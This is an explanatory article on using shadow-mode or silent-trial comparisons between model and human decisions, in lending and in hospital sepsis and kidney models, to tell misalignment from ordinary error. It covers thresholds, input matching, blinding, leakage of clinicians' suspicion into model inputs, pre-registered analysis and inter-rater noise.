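# Shadow-mode comparison with human decisions and what it can reveal about model misalignment

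## What shadow mode is and what a divergence can mean

Shadow mode means running a model on live cases and logging its outputs without letting them affect the outcome. For example, a bank considering an automated loan model can run it on every application and store its decisions while loan officers continue to decide which loans to approve. After a few months, the bank has two decisions on each application, one from a person and one from the model, and can examine the cases where they differ. Each of these cases is called a divergence, regardless of which decision was right.

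Most organisations make the comparison to find out whether a model works well enough to use. It may also provide evidence of whether the model is misaligned, which is harder to determine. A misaligned model pursues aims or trade-offs other than those its principals intend. The principals are the people or institutions whose aims the model should serve. In the bank's case, they are its owners and managers, and may not include the loan officer who works beside the model.

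### Shadow mode in practice

*Shadow mode deployments*, by the engineer nlathia, describes releasing a software system in one of three states: off, on or shadow. When off, the system only returns a default value. In shadow mode, it does all its work and logs its decision, but still returns the default value, so nothing downstream acts on the decision. nlathia's team used shadow mode for text classifiers that would eventually trigger automatic replies to customers. The system sent none of these replies while staff checked a sample of the logged decisions by hand, and within days the team had accuracy figures from live conversations. Before that, it had only old conversations with unreliable tags.

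Shadow mode usually comes between laboratory tests and real use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it fourth of six steps, after offline tests, simulator stress tests and replay in a software copy of the real system, and before a "canary" release, in which the model controls a small share of real traffic. Users never receive the new model's decisions in shadow mode, whereas some do in an A/B test. This makes shadow mode safe, but it also means that a shadow run can't show how users would respond to those decisions. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) said that a shadow run can show what a new set of features would do without putting them into production, but the study also notes that the method fails for products such as recommender systems, where the goal is to measure how users respond.

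Hospitals call shadow mode a silent trial. Clinicians do not see the model's outputs, so the outputs cannot change a patient's care. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also uses the names "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". It describes how a hospital can use these trials not only to measure accuracy but also to test whether the system fits its workflow, choose the risk levels that separate categories of patients, and check for unfairness among its own patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports one such evaluation, in which the system's findings were hidden from radiologists and reviewed only afterwards. Formal guidelines for running silent trials do not yet exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

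In lending, the comparison is often between a new model and the one already in use. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab wrote with a working group of banks, describes "swapset" analysis, in which a lender studies the applicants whom one model would approve and the other would reject. The industry calls the current model the champion and the new one the challenger, but a challenger may or may not run in shadow mode. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a system for scoring small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, the challengers run in parallel with the champion. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, the challenger strategies act on a portion of real accounts, so they are live tests.

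Car makers, most famously Tesla, run driving software in the background while a person drives, and log where its choice would have differed.

### Shadow logs, overrides and disengagements

In a shadow log, the human decides without seeing the model's output, so the two decisions are independent, at least for that case. The log also covers every case, including those on which the human and the model agree. Shadow logs are easy to confuse with two other records of disagreement between humans and models.

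An override is a human decision against a model recommendation that the human has seen. Lenders track overrides carefully. Open Risk Manual, an online reference on financial risk, separates high-side overrides, where a person rejects an applicant whom the system would accept, from low-side overrides, where a person accepts one whom the system would reject. An override log is an incomplete record of divergences because it omits every case in which the officer would have decided differently alone but went along with the system. Researchers call this pull toward the machine's answer automation bias, and the chest X-ray evaluation avoided it by hiding the model's outputs. According to the FDIC manual for examiners, override rates may also rise while staff get used to a new scoring system. Such a rise reflects their confidence in the system as much as the system's quality.

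A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, started by the human or by the system. The model has been driving, so the person takes over a situation that the model helped to create. The record also depends heavily on what companies must report. The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation that followed a failure of the technology or that safe operation required. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) argues in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that in practice companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, so the figures included many events that had little to do with safety. The rules the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) instead require companies to report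 takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. If a test driver takes over because a car with no malfunction follows traffic too closely, the new reports would seem to leave that out. This may be sensible for safety statistics, but it removes some of the most interesting cases for anyone looking for misalignment.

### Estimates and thresholds

Many decisions combine an estimate of how probable something is with a decision threshold, the estimated probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to another.

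For a loan, the threshold follows from what the lender stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant defaults, *G* the lender's gain if the applicant repays, and *L* its loss if the applicant defaults. Declining brings in nothing and costs nothing. Approving is worth, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

The lender should approve when this is above zero, that is, when *G* is greater than *p* × (*G* + *L*). Dividing both sides by *G* + *L* gives the rule:

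approve if *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Two lenders can decide differently about the same applicant without either misjudging the risk. Suppose both put the risk of default at 8% and would gain 1 if the loan is repaid, but one would lose 9 on a default and the other would lose 19. The first lender's threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so it approves, since approving is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20. The second lender's threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so it declines, since approving is worth 0.92 − 1.52 = −0.60.

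Lenders rarely write the rule down this way, but they do something close to it. The FDIC describes banks setting a cut-off score by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans, often including marketing and service costs, and says the result reflects the bank's tolerance for risk. Some banks use several cut-offs for different groups of customers. A lender with a public duty to serve a poor region might also count declining a loan as a cost, which would raise its threshold for declining one.

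### Misalignment and ordinary error

Separating a model's estimate from its threshold helps to distinguish misalignment from a failure to achieve the intended aim. Suppose a lender intends a risk threshold of 5%, and an applicant's true risk is 8%. One model uses the 5% threshold but estimates the risk at 4%, so it approves. Another estimates the risk correctly but uses a 10% threshold, so it approves too. The log records the same decision for both. The first model applied the lender's threshold to a wrong estimate, which is a plain failure. The second is misaligned, because its threshold accepts a risk that the lender would have refused.

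A wrong constant or a wrong target is enough to make a model misaligned in this sense, without anything like a motive. If a bank cares about losses over the whole life of a loan and its model learned to predict missed payments in the first year, the model can become very good at a task that isn't quite the one the bank wanted done. This is one reason why bank validators, as FinRegLab notes, check both whether the predicted outcome suits the model's purpose and how accurately the model predicts it.

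Decisions alone are often not enough to distinguish the two problems. A model that reports exactly half the true risk and applies a 5% threshold will approve the same applicants as a model that reports the true risk and applies a 10% threshold. Telling them apart requires the risk estimates and a way to check those estimates against what happened. A score must also be calibrated, meaning matched to real default rates, before it can serve as an estimate. In an FDIC example, an industry chart predicts 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank sees 5 in 20. A lender with a 10% threshold would approve applicants with that score if it used the chart's figure of 5% and decline them if it used its own figure of 25%, with no change in what it values.

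The AUROC (often shortened to AUC), the most common measure of a model's estimates, does not help here. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; in lending, this means giving a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The silent trial* reports that a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it first ran on live patients. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, it stays the same if the model halves every estimate or if someone moves the threshold from 5% to 10%. A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still lend on terms that its owner would reject. The 75 evaluations in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* overwhelmingly reported the AUROC and similar technical measures, and far fewer checked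 the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient.

### Ten thousand loan applications

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs a loan model in shadow mode on 10,000 applications while its loan officers make the actual decisions.

| | Model approves | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves | 6,200 | 800 | 7,000 |
| Human declines | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
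| Total | 6,800 | 3,200 | 10,000 |

The officers and the model disagree on 1,400 applications, or 14%, even though the officers approve 70% of applicants and the model 68%. The rates are close because the 600 applications that only the model approves offset most of the 800 that only the officers approve. A manager who saw only the two rates would think the officers and the model were nearly interchangeable.

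The officers approve slightly more people, so it is tempting to suppose that they simply accept more risk. But that cannot be the whole story. If the officers and the model made identical estimates and differed only in that the officers' threshold was higher, then every applicant whom the model approved would pass the officers' test as well, and the 600 would be zero. If the model had the higher threshold, the 800 would be zero. So as long as each side applies a single threshold to everyone, at least 600 of the divergences must have some other cause. (If the thresholds vary with the size or type of loan, the argument no longer holds, and the bank would have to repeat it within each type.)

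### Why a person and a model decide differently

Different estimates and different thresholds are two of the possible causes. A fuller list looks like this, with examples from the loan desk:

- The two sides have different information. The officer has seen a letter confirming a new job; the model has twelve months of bank transactions that the officer never opened.
- They have the same information and draw different estimates from it. The officer reads three short jobs in two years as a 12% risk and the model puts it at 6%.
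- Their thresholds or aims differ, as with the two lenders who both estimated 8%.
- One of them is inconsistent. An officer might decline on a Friday afternoon a file that the same officer would have approved on Monday. Models can vary as well, if they choose their outputs partly at random. The sample code for shadow validation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* switches this randomness off, which is not an option with loan officers.
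- The instructions are ambiguous. The bank's policy excludes applicants with "unstable income", and nobody has said whether that covers a ski instructor who has worked every winter for ten years.
- More than one action is acceptable. For an applicant at 10%, a lender with a 10% threshold gains the same on average from either decision. Some banks recognise such a zone openly and send the middle band of scores for further review.
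- The comparison itself is faulty. The model scored the application as first submitted and the officer decided after a correction, or the system stored "refer to a colleague" as "decline". FinRegLab also warns that a mismatch in software versions can quietly shift a model's outputs, in which case the log holds decisions that the model would not have made in the form the bank tested.

Several of these causes fit none of the three categories reviewers usually want to use, which are model error, human error, and a difference in values. If the officer knew about the new job and the model did not, both may have reasoned well from the information they had, and the remedy is to give the model the letter. If the policy is ambiguous, the fault lies with whoever wrote it. If both actions are acceptable, there is nothing to correct, and if the records do not match, there may have been no disagreement.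 Inconsistency can be classed as human error, but the fit is poor because the same officer might have sided with the model a day later, and such a case provides little evidence about the model either way.

Banks use benchmarks, which are alternative predictions, to check a model before outcomes are known. According to the FDIC manual, a difference between the model and the benchmark does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong, because the two may rest on different data or methods, and examiners should ask whether the bank has looked into the source of the difference. In a shadow-mode comparison, the officers' decisions are the benchmark. The officers are often well informed, but a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

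Causes of divergence can also combine or cancel out. Suppose an officer estimates an applicant's risk at 4% and approves anyone below 5%, while the model estimates it at 8% and approves anyone below 10%. Both approve, so the case counts among the 6,200 agreements, even though they disagree about the applicant's risk and about how much risk is tolerable.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow deployment alongside a rental assistance programme that shows how hard it can be to tell why a model and a human process diverge. In September 2022 the researchers' model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness within the next 12 months. The existing process gave rental assistance to only 12 of them. Over roughly the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and the researchers count 17 people whom their list would have reached and the existing process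 missed. This is decent evidence that the model found people in need, but weaker evidence that the existing process misjudged anyone's risk, because a programme may allocate rent money on grounds other than the probability of homelessness, such as who applied first or who faced eviction that month. The researchers also had aims besides predicting risk, and chose the best-performing model among those that met their equity goals. The divergence over the other 88 people could reflect poor estimates, different aims, missing information or some mixture, and the count is not enough to determine which.

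Even when reviewers can show that a divergence comes from different aims, they still have to ask whether the model or the human staff departed from the principals' aims. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on riskier and more complex ones. Its advantage was more pronounced at underwriting thresholds with a high potential for agency conflict, where an underwriter's own interests could conflict with the lender's. The pattern does not prove any underwriter's motives, and weaker judgement on hard cases probably explains part of it. But if the officers in the loan example earn a bonus for each approval, and made some of their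 800 extra approvals for that reason, the model that declined those applicants would be closer to the bank's aims than the officers were. A reviewer who took the officers as the standard would record each of those cases as a model error.

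## Setting up a fair comparison

Some causes of divergence between the model and the loan officers are unrelated to judgement or aims. A bank can remove these causes, or at least record them, before assessing who was right about a loan. It has to do most of this before the run begins, because the log will contain only what was stored. The steps are to fix which decision is being compared and when it is made, freeze the model, match its inputs to the officers', hide its output from them, record what they knew and how they reached their decisions, and write down the analysis.

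### Fixing the decision and its moment

The model and the human have to answer the same question at the same time. In the loan example, the question is whether to approve or decline an application as it stands when the officer decides. If officers may also refer a file to a colleague, the log needs a third value so that referrals are not recorded as declines.

Timing is easier to get wrong. If the model scores each application when it arrives on Monday, and the officer decides on Thursday after two more payslips have come in, some of the 1,400 divergences will be due only to the payslips. Giving the model later data than the officer had is worse. If the bank runs the model in a monthly batch, the account data may include the weeks after the officer's decision, when some borrowers have already missed a payment, and the model will look far better than it is. The bank can avoid both problems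 by saving a copy of the file when the officer decides and running the model on that copy.

In hospitals, a model may produce a new score every few minutes, so the result of a comparison can depend on which moment is chosen. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 for this model, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and he considered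 Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

### Freezing the model

Suppose the bank's supplier updated the loan model halfway through the run. The old version approved 3,000 of the first 5,000 applications (60%), and the new one approved 3,800 of the next 5,000 (76%). The bank's table would show 6,800 approvals, or 68%, which is neither version's approval rate. The 1,400 divergences would also combine both versions' disagreements with the officers.

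The bank should freeze everything that turns a file into a decision, including the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs, the threshold and, for a language model, the prompt. In a silent trial at nine hospitals in the northeastern US, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues kept the version, training parameters and calibration of Epic's newer sepsis model unchanged for more than five months (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). A team that finds a fault during a run should repair it and restart on new cases, because the results of a model adjusted to fit one batch will overstate how well it performs on others.

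### Matching the inputs

A model can receive the right case in the wrong form. *The silent trial*, the Toronto study in which a kidney model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, shows how much damage this can do. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. The condition can resolve by itself, but some infants need surgery for an obstruction, and the model estimated which ones would. The higher figure came from cases held back from the original data. The lower one came from 523 kidneys of new patients, on whom a separate research group ran the model silently from August to December 2020. (There were only 150 children, because the team counted a kidney again at each scan.)

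The team considered missed cases particularly harmful, so it chose the model's cut-off in advance, aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. At that cut-off, the model flagged all 523 cases. Surgeons operated in 136 of them, so the model disagreed with them in the other 387 (74%), always by favouring surgery. The model ranked obstructed kidneys no better than chance, whereas a model whose only fault was a low threshold would still rank them above the others. Someone who saw only the decisions would miss this and might conclude that the model was misaligned, giving far too much weight to missed cases and far too little to needless operations.

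The main cause of the low AUROC was the image format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and the usual cropping and normalisation did not remove the difference. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with patient age and kidney side as extra inputs. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. But adding age and side without converting the images raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

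The model had not received images in the form it had learned from, so "bad judgement" describes its original failure poorly. Misaligned aims do not explain the failure either, because the training cases and the outcome the model predicted were the same when it scored 0.50 as when it scored 0.84. One extra step in preparing the files made most of the difference.

After the repair, the image-only model caught 99% of the kidneys that went to surgery at its preset cut-off, but it cleared only 26% of the others, compared with 69% in the original test. Its ranking of the kidneys had largely recovered, but its scores were still too high for the cut-off, so it would have kept recommending surgery far more often than the team intended. The team then retrained the model on the old and new data together and tested it on 711 further scans. The AUROC was 0.92, and the model cleared 52% of the kidneys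 that did not go to surgery.

Even the AUROC of 0.92 measures how well the model predicted whether surgeons would operate, not how well it detected obstruction. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and it acknowledges that whether a child has surgery can depend on patients' preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have healed by itself, a model that correctly predicted no need for surgery would be marked wrong.

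Replaying old cases through the live system can catch faults in the inputs before a run starts. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) includes this step in its protocol for a silent trial of a model that estimates the risk that a patient in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit will deteriorate. Past signals from bedside monitors are fed through the new system, and its intermediate results and final output are compared with those of an existing implementation. But the replay has to start from the raw source. If the Toronto kidney team had replayed its old JPEGs, everything would have matched. To catch the fault, the team would have needed to export some old scans again, the way the clinic was exporting new ones.

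### Keeping the officers blind

Officers must not see the model's output before they decide, or anything derived from it, such as a queue sorted by predicted risk. Otherwise, the 8,600 agreements in the loan example could include an unknown number of cases in which officers followed the model's output because of automation bias. Researchers can't always guarantee blinding. In a study at the hospital system Cedars-Sinai, for example, physicians may have seen the AI's advice.

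The intensive care protocol of Tonekaboni and colleagues collects a blind judgement from each evaluator before showing them the model's output. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients' care while taking part. At the bedside, a trainee scans a code that opens the patient's page on a tablet and enters an estimate of the patient's risk. The tablet then shows the model's estimate, which the trainee can correct, with a note explaining why. Only the trainee's first estimate is independent of the model, so it is the one to compare with the model's. The later estimate is useful for measuring how much seeing the model's output changes trainees' minds.

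### Recording what the officers knew and why they decided

Trainees sent to the bedside also have information that the model lacks, because they can see the child and the model has only the monitor signals. Similarly, an officer at the bank may have read a letter about a new job. If nobody records the letter, an officer who approved the loan because of it will seem more tolerant of risk. The officer should record it when deciding, because by the time a reviewer asks, the officer may have forgotten the letter or learned how the loan turned out.

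The officer should also record an estimate of the risk, even a rough one, and a short reason. The estimate matters because a bare "decline" could come from a high estimate or a low threshold. For the applicant with three short jobs in two years, a useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File as saved | Thursday 14:10, when the officer decided |
| Model version | 2.3, unchanged since the run began |
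| Model's estimate, threshold and decision | 6%, 10%, approve |
| Officer's estimate and decision | 12%, decline |
| Officer's confidence | Low |
| Officer's reason | Three short jobs in two years |
| Information the model did not have | None |
| Officer saw the model's output | No |

This entry narrows the possible causes considerably. The model and the officer had the same information, and their estimates fell on opposite sides of 10%, so the bank can explain their disagreement without assuming they used different thresholds. The officer's low confidence also suggests that another officer, or the same one on another day, might have approved the loan. Without these fields, the log would show only that the model approved an applicant whom the officer declined, as in 599 other cases.

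Stated reasons are imperfect evidence because people do not always know why they made a decision. Writing them down also takes time, so a bank that can't ask for reasons on every file should choose a random sample in advance. If it asked only about cases where the model disagreed, officers would soon work out what the request meant and would no longer be blind to the model's decisions.

### When the model's inputs contain the human's suspicion

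Even when the model's output is hidden from the human decision-maker, the human's judgment can still affect that output through the input data. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria, or a lactate test, which helps to show how ill the patient is. The order goes into the patient's record, and a model that uses the record as input can raise its score because of the order. When the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis some hours later, the model appears in the log to have agreed with the doctor and predicted the illness, although it may have added nothing to what the doctor already suspected.

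Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this affected the first version of Epic's model, over 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. The researchers used orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. They then calculated the AUROC three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

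- With every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87.
- With only the predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62.
- With only the predictions made before any of the orders as well, it was 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the share of sepsis cases that the model caught fell from 79% to 38% and then to 20%.

Part of the final drop comes from timing rather than the model's reliance on clinicians, because any model has less data and a harder task earlier in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, probably in part because antibiotics were among its inputs. The Epic model's scores could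 trigger alerts, so the study was not a silent trial. The researchers doubt that this changed the result, because an earlier study that excluded patients eligible for alerts found similar performance.

The problem is not limited to sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million US hospital admissions using only demographics, admission details and the first day's billing charges. The charges listed which tests and drugs a patient had received, but not the test results. The models still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The comparison is rough, because the published model used data from two hospitals and the billing data came from 973. Even so, it suggests that much of a model's apparent knowledge of a patient's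 body can come from what doctors chose to do. Doctors tend to order tests at unusual hours when they are worried about a patient, and the paper cites a finding that patients with normal white blood cell counts from such tests survived less often over three years than patients with abnormal counts.

Loan files can contain the same kind of trace. Suppose officers who feel uneasy about an applicant ask for extra payslips, and the system stores the request. A model that uses this field will decline many of the same applicants as the officers, and some of the 2,400 shared refusals will reflect the officers' own doubts. These agreements provide little evidence that the model can assess risk, or that it weighs risk as the bank would want. The model may also stop refusing these applicants once it replaces the officers. If no officer reads the files, nobody requests extra payslips, and the model will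 treat the empty field as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A bank can look for this by repeating the comparison on each file as it stood before the officer first acted on it, as Kamran and colleagues did with patients. It can also train a second model only on the officers' actions, following Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, and see whether the model under test does better.

### Later versions of the Epic model

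Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. It performs better than the first, and most of its accuracy seems to remain when predictions made after clinicians acted are excluded.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. But the second version was sending live alerts during the test, while the first ran silently. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both, so an alert could help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis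 case. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, though they also point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the second version and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

The silent trial by Dutta and colleagues avoids this problem. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition the model was trained on. It did not fall when the researchers kept only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. The researchers conclude that the model did not lose significant accuracy before clinical recognition. The lactate result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, especially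 as lactate was the most common first order in the Michigan study. A change in which patients remained in the analysis might explain some of the drop. The model still seems to have detected signs of sepsis that clinicians had not yet acted on, though perhaps fewer than an AUROC of 0.89 would suggest.

Other results are a reason for caution about any single figure. A review by Northwell Health researchers, reported by TechTarget, covered outside tests of several Epic tools up to August 2025 and put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, so the same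 cut-off would have worked quite differently at different hospitals.

### Writing down the analysis in advance

The same loan table gives several headline figures. The model and the officers disagreed on 14% of applicants overall. The officers declined 9% of the applicants whom the model approved (600 of 6,800) and approved 25% of those whom it declined (800 of 3,200). The model approved 20% of the applicants whom the officers declined (600 of 3,000). A manager who wants to adopt the model can therefore quote the 9% instead of the 25% that a sceptic might quote.

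Evaluators have much more choice in how to analyse a model that updates its score all day. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second Epic version silently in three Boston-area hospitals, over 31,951 hospitalizations. First they gave each patient one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. Then they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight. The AUROC was 0.62. When they also silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, it fell to 0.53. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 under the first method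 to 24 under the second.

The researchers argue that the first method overstates the model's performance, because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began to choose which scores to count. They accept that the hourly method depends on choices, such as the length of the window, and that different methods may suit different purposes. A team that picked its method after seeing these results could describe the same model as either excellent or nearly useless.

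The comparison also needs a fixed definition of the outcome. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same scores and found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

Before the run starts, the bank should write down its main figure, which applications it will exclude, how it will count referrals and repeat applicants, and what result would count against the model. It can still follow up on patterns it notices later, but it should label them as later findings and test them on new applications, because some striking patterns will appear by chance among 1,400 divergences.

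### Checking the record against what happened

The plan also has to say how the bank or hospital will establish the truth. In the kidney trial, the truth was the decision to operate. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only after clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised or treated would not appear as sepsis. Treatment can also prevent the outcome a model predicted. In each case, researchers can calculate an AUROC from the stored data without checking what was wrong with the patient.

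Someone therefore has to compare the stored data with the actual cases. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random patient records to confirm that their database queries and definitions worked. That is a small number compared with 198,494 encounters, but enough to expose a gross error. Many teams seem to do less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria for a silent trial. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical truth on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Adelaide University, whose researchers led the review, adds that some trials used measures with no clinical use and others did not describe how the model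 performed in a clinical setting.

A bank can make a similar check in an afternoon. It can pull fifty files at random, including some on which the officer and the model agreed, and ask the officers who handled them whether the log accurately records the file they saw and the decision they made.

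## Measuring how much humans disagree with one another

An accurate log shows that the officers and the model disagreed on 14% of applications, but the bank can conclude little from this figure until it knows how often officers disagree with one another. If two officers would disagree on about 12% of applications, the model differs from an officer roughly as much as another officer would, whereas if they would disagree on only 2%, the model disagrees with officers far more often than they disagree with one another.

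Everyday work does not produce this baseline, because only one officer handles each application. Firms sometimes discover the disagreement by accident. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who mistakenly sent the same application file to two offices of a financial services firm and received very different quotes, although both offices had the same guidelines. A bank can run this test on purpose by giving a second officer a random sample of the saved files. The second officer must decide without seeing the first officer's decision or the model's.

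### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who approve most applicants will often agree even if neither of them reads the files. Kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two decision-makers beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the loan example, the officers and the model agree on 6,200 approvals and 2,400 refusals, so observed agreement is 86%. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated decision-makers would agree if they had the same approval rates as the officers and the model. Both would approve 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of the time and both would decline 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6% of the time, for a total of 57.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.288 / 0.428, or about 0.67.

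Now suppose that two officers who each approve 70% of applicants read the same files and agree on 88% of them.

| | Officers and model | Two officers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 70% and 68% | 70% and 70% |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 57.2% | 58% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Kappa depends heavily on the approval rate. If two officers each approved 95% of applicants and never declined the same person, they would agree on 90% of files. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa would be slightly below zero. A bank should therefore compare kappas only between groups of applications with similar approval rates, and report the raw agreement as well.

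### Why the two-point gap is misleading

The two disagreement rates do not show which files people disagree about, and very different situations can produce the same rates. Subtracting 12% from 14% therefore does not mean that only 2% of cases, or 200 applications, need explaining.

Suppose the officers have no settled view on 2,400 applications and decide each one as if by coin flip, but would all decide the other 7,600 the same way. Two officers then disagree on half of the 2,400, which is 12% of all applications. The model also disagrees with the officer on about half of the 2,400, whatever it decides. In the remaining 200 divergences, the model goes against every officer in the bank, so the subtraction gives the right answer.

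At another bank, the officers might have a usual decision for every application, and each officer might depart from it at random on about 6.4% of applications. Two officers would again disagree on 12%, but a model that always made the usual decision would disagree with an officer on only 6.4%. To reach 14%, the model would have to depart from the usual decision on about 870 applications, more than four times the number found by subtraction.

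The bank can find out which situation it is in by giving a sample of the files to several more officers. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that having twelve underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements, and leave only the bias. Averaging twelve independent estimates actually reduces random scatter by a factor of about 3.5 rather than eliminating it. Still, if ten of twelve officers would approve an applicant whom the model declines, one officer's bad day can't plausibly explain the disagreement.

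The gap may also be too small to measure. If the second officer reads 500 files, the 88% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so the true gap could be zero or 5 points. Narrowing the uncertainty to 1 point either way would take about 4,000 files.

Human disagreement also doesn't show that a model's divergence from a human decision is harmless. When two officers disagree about an applicant, the model's decision has to match one of theirs, but the model can still reach it for a reason that neither officer would accept.

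### Severity, kinds of case and bad days

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that organisations greatly underestimate how much their professionals disagree. According to *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), the book separates three sources of variation. Level noise is a difference in general severity, pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases, and occasion noise is one person's inconsistency from one time to another.

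Two officers' estimates of default risk for the same two applicants can illustrate all three:

| | Teacher | Ski instructor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Officer B | 6% | 14% | 10% |

Officer B's estimates are 4 points higher than A's on average, which is level noise. The gap is 2 points for the teacher and 6 for the ski instructor, so B also seems to distrust seasonal income, which would be pattern noise. But suppose B reads the ski instructor's file again a month later, does not recognise it, and puts the risk at 9%. The gap with A is now 1 point, and the apparent distrust of seasonal income may have been only B's mood that day. The bank needs repeat readings to tell a lasting reaction from a passing one. Such inconsistency is common even in work with a reputation for precision. According to strategy+business, fingerprint examiners have changed their opinions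 when they saw the same prints weeks later.

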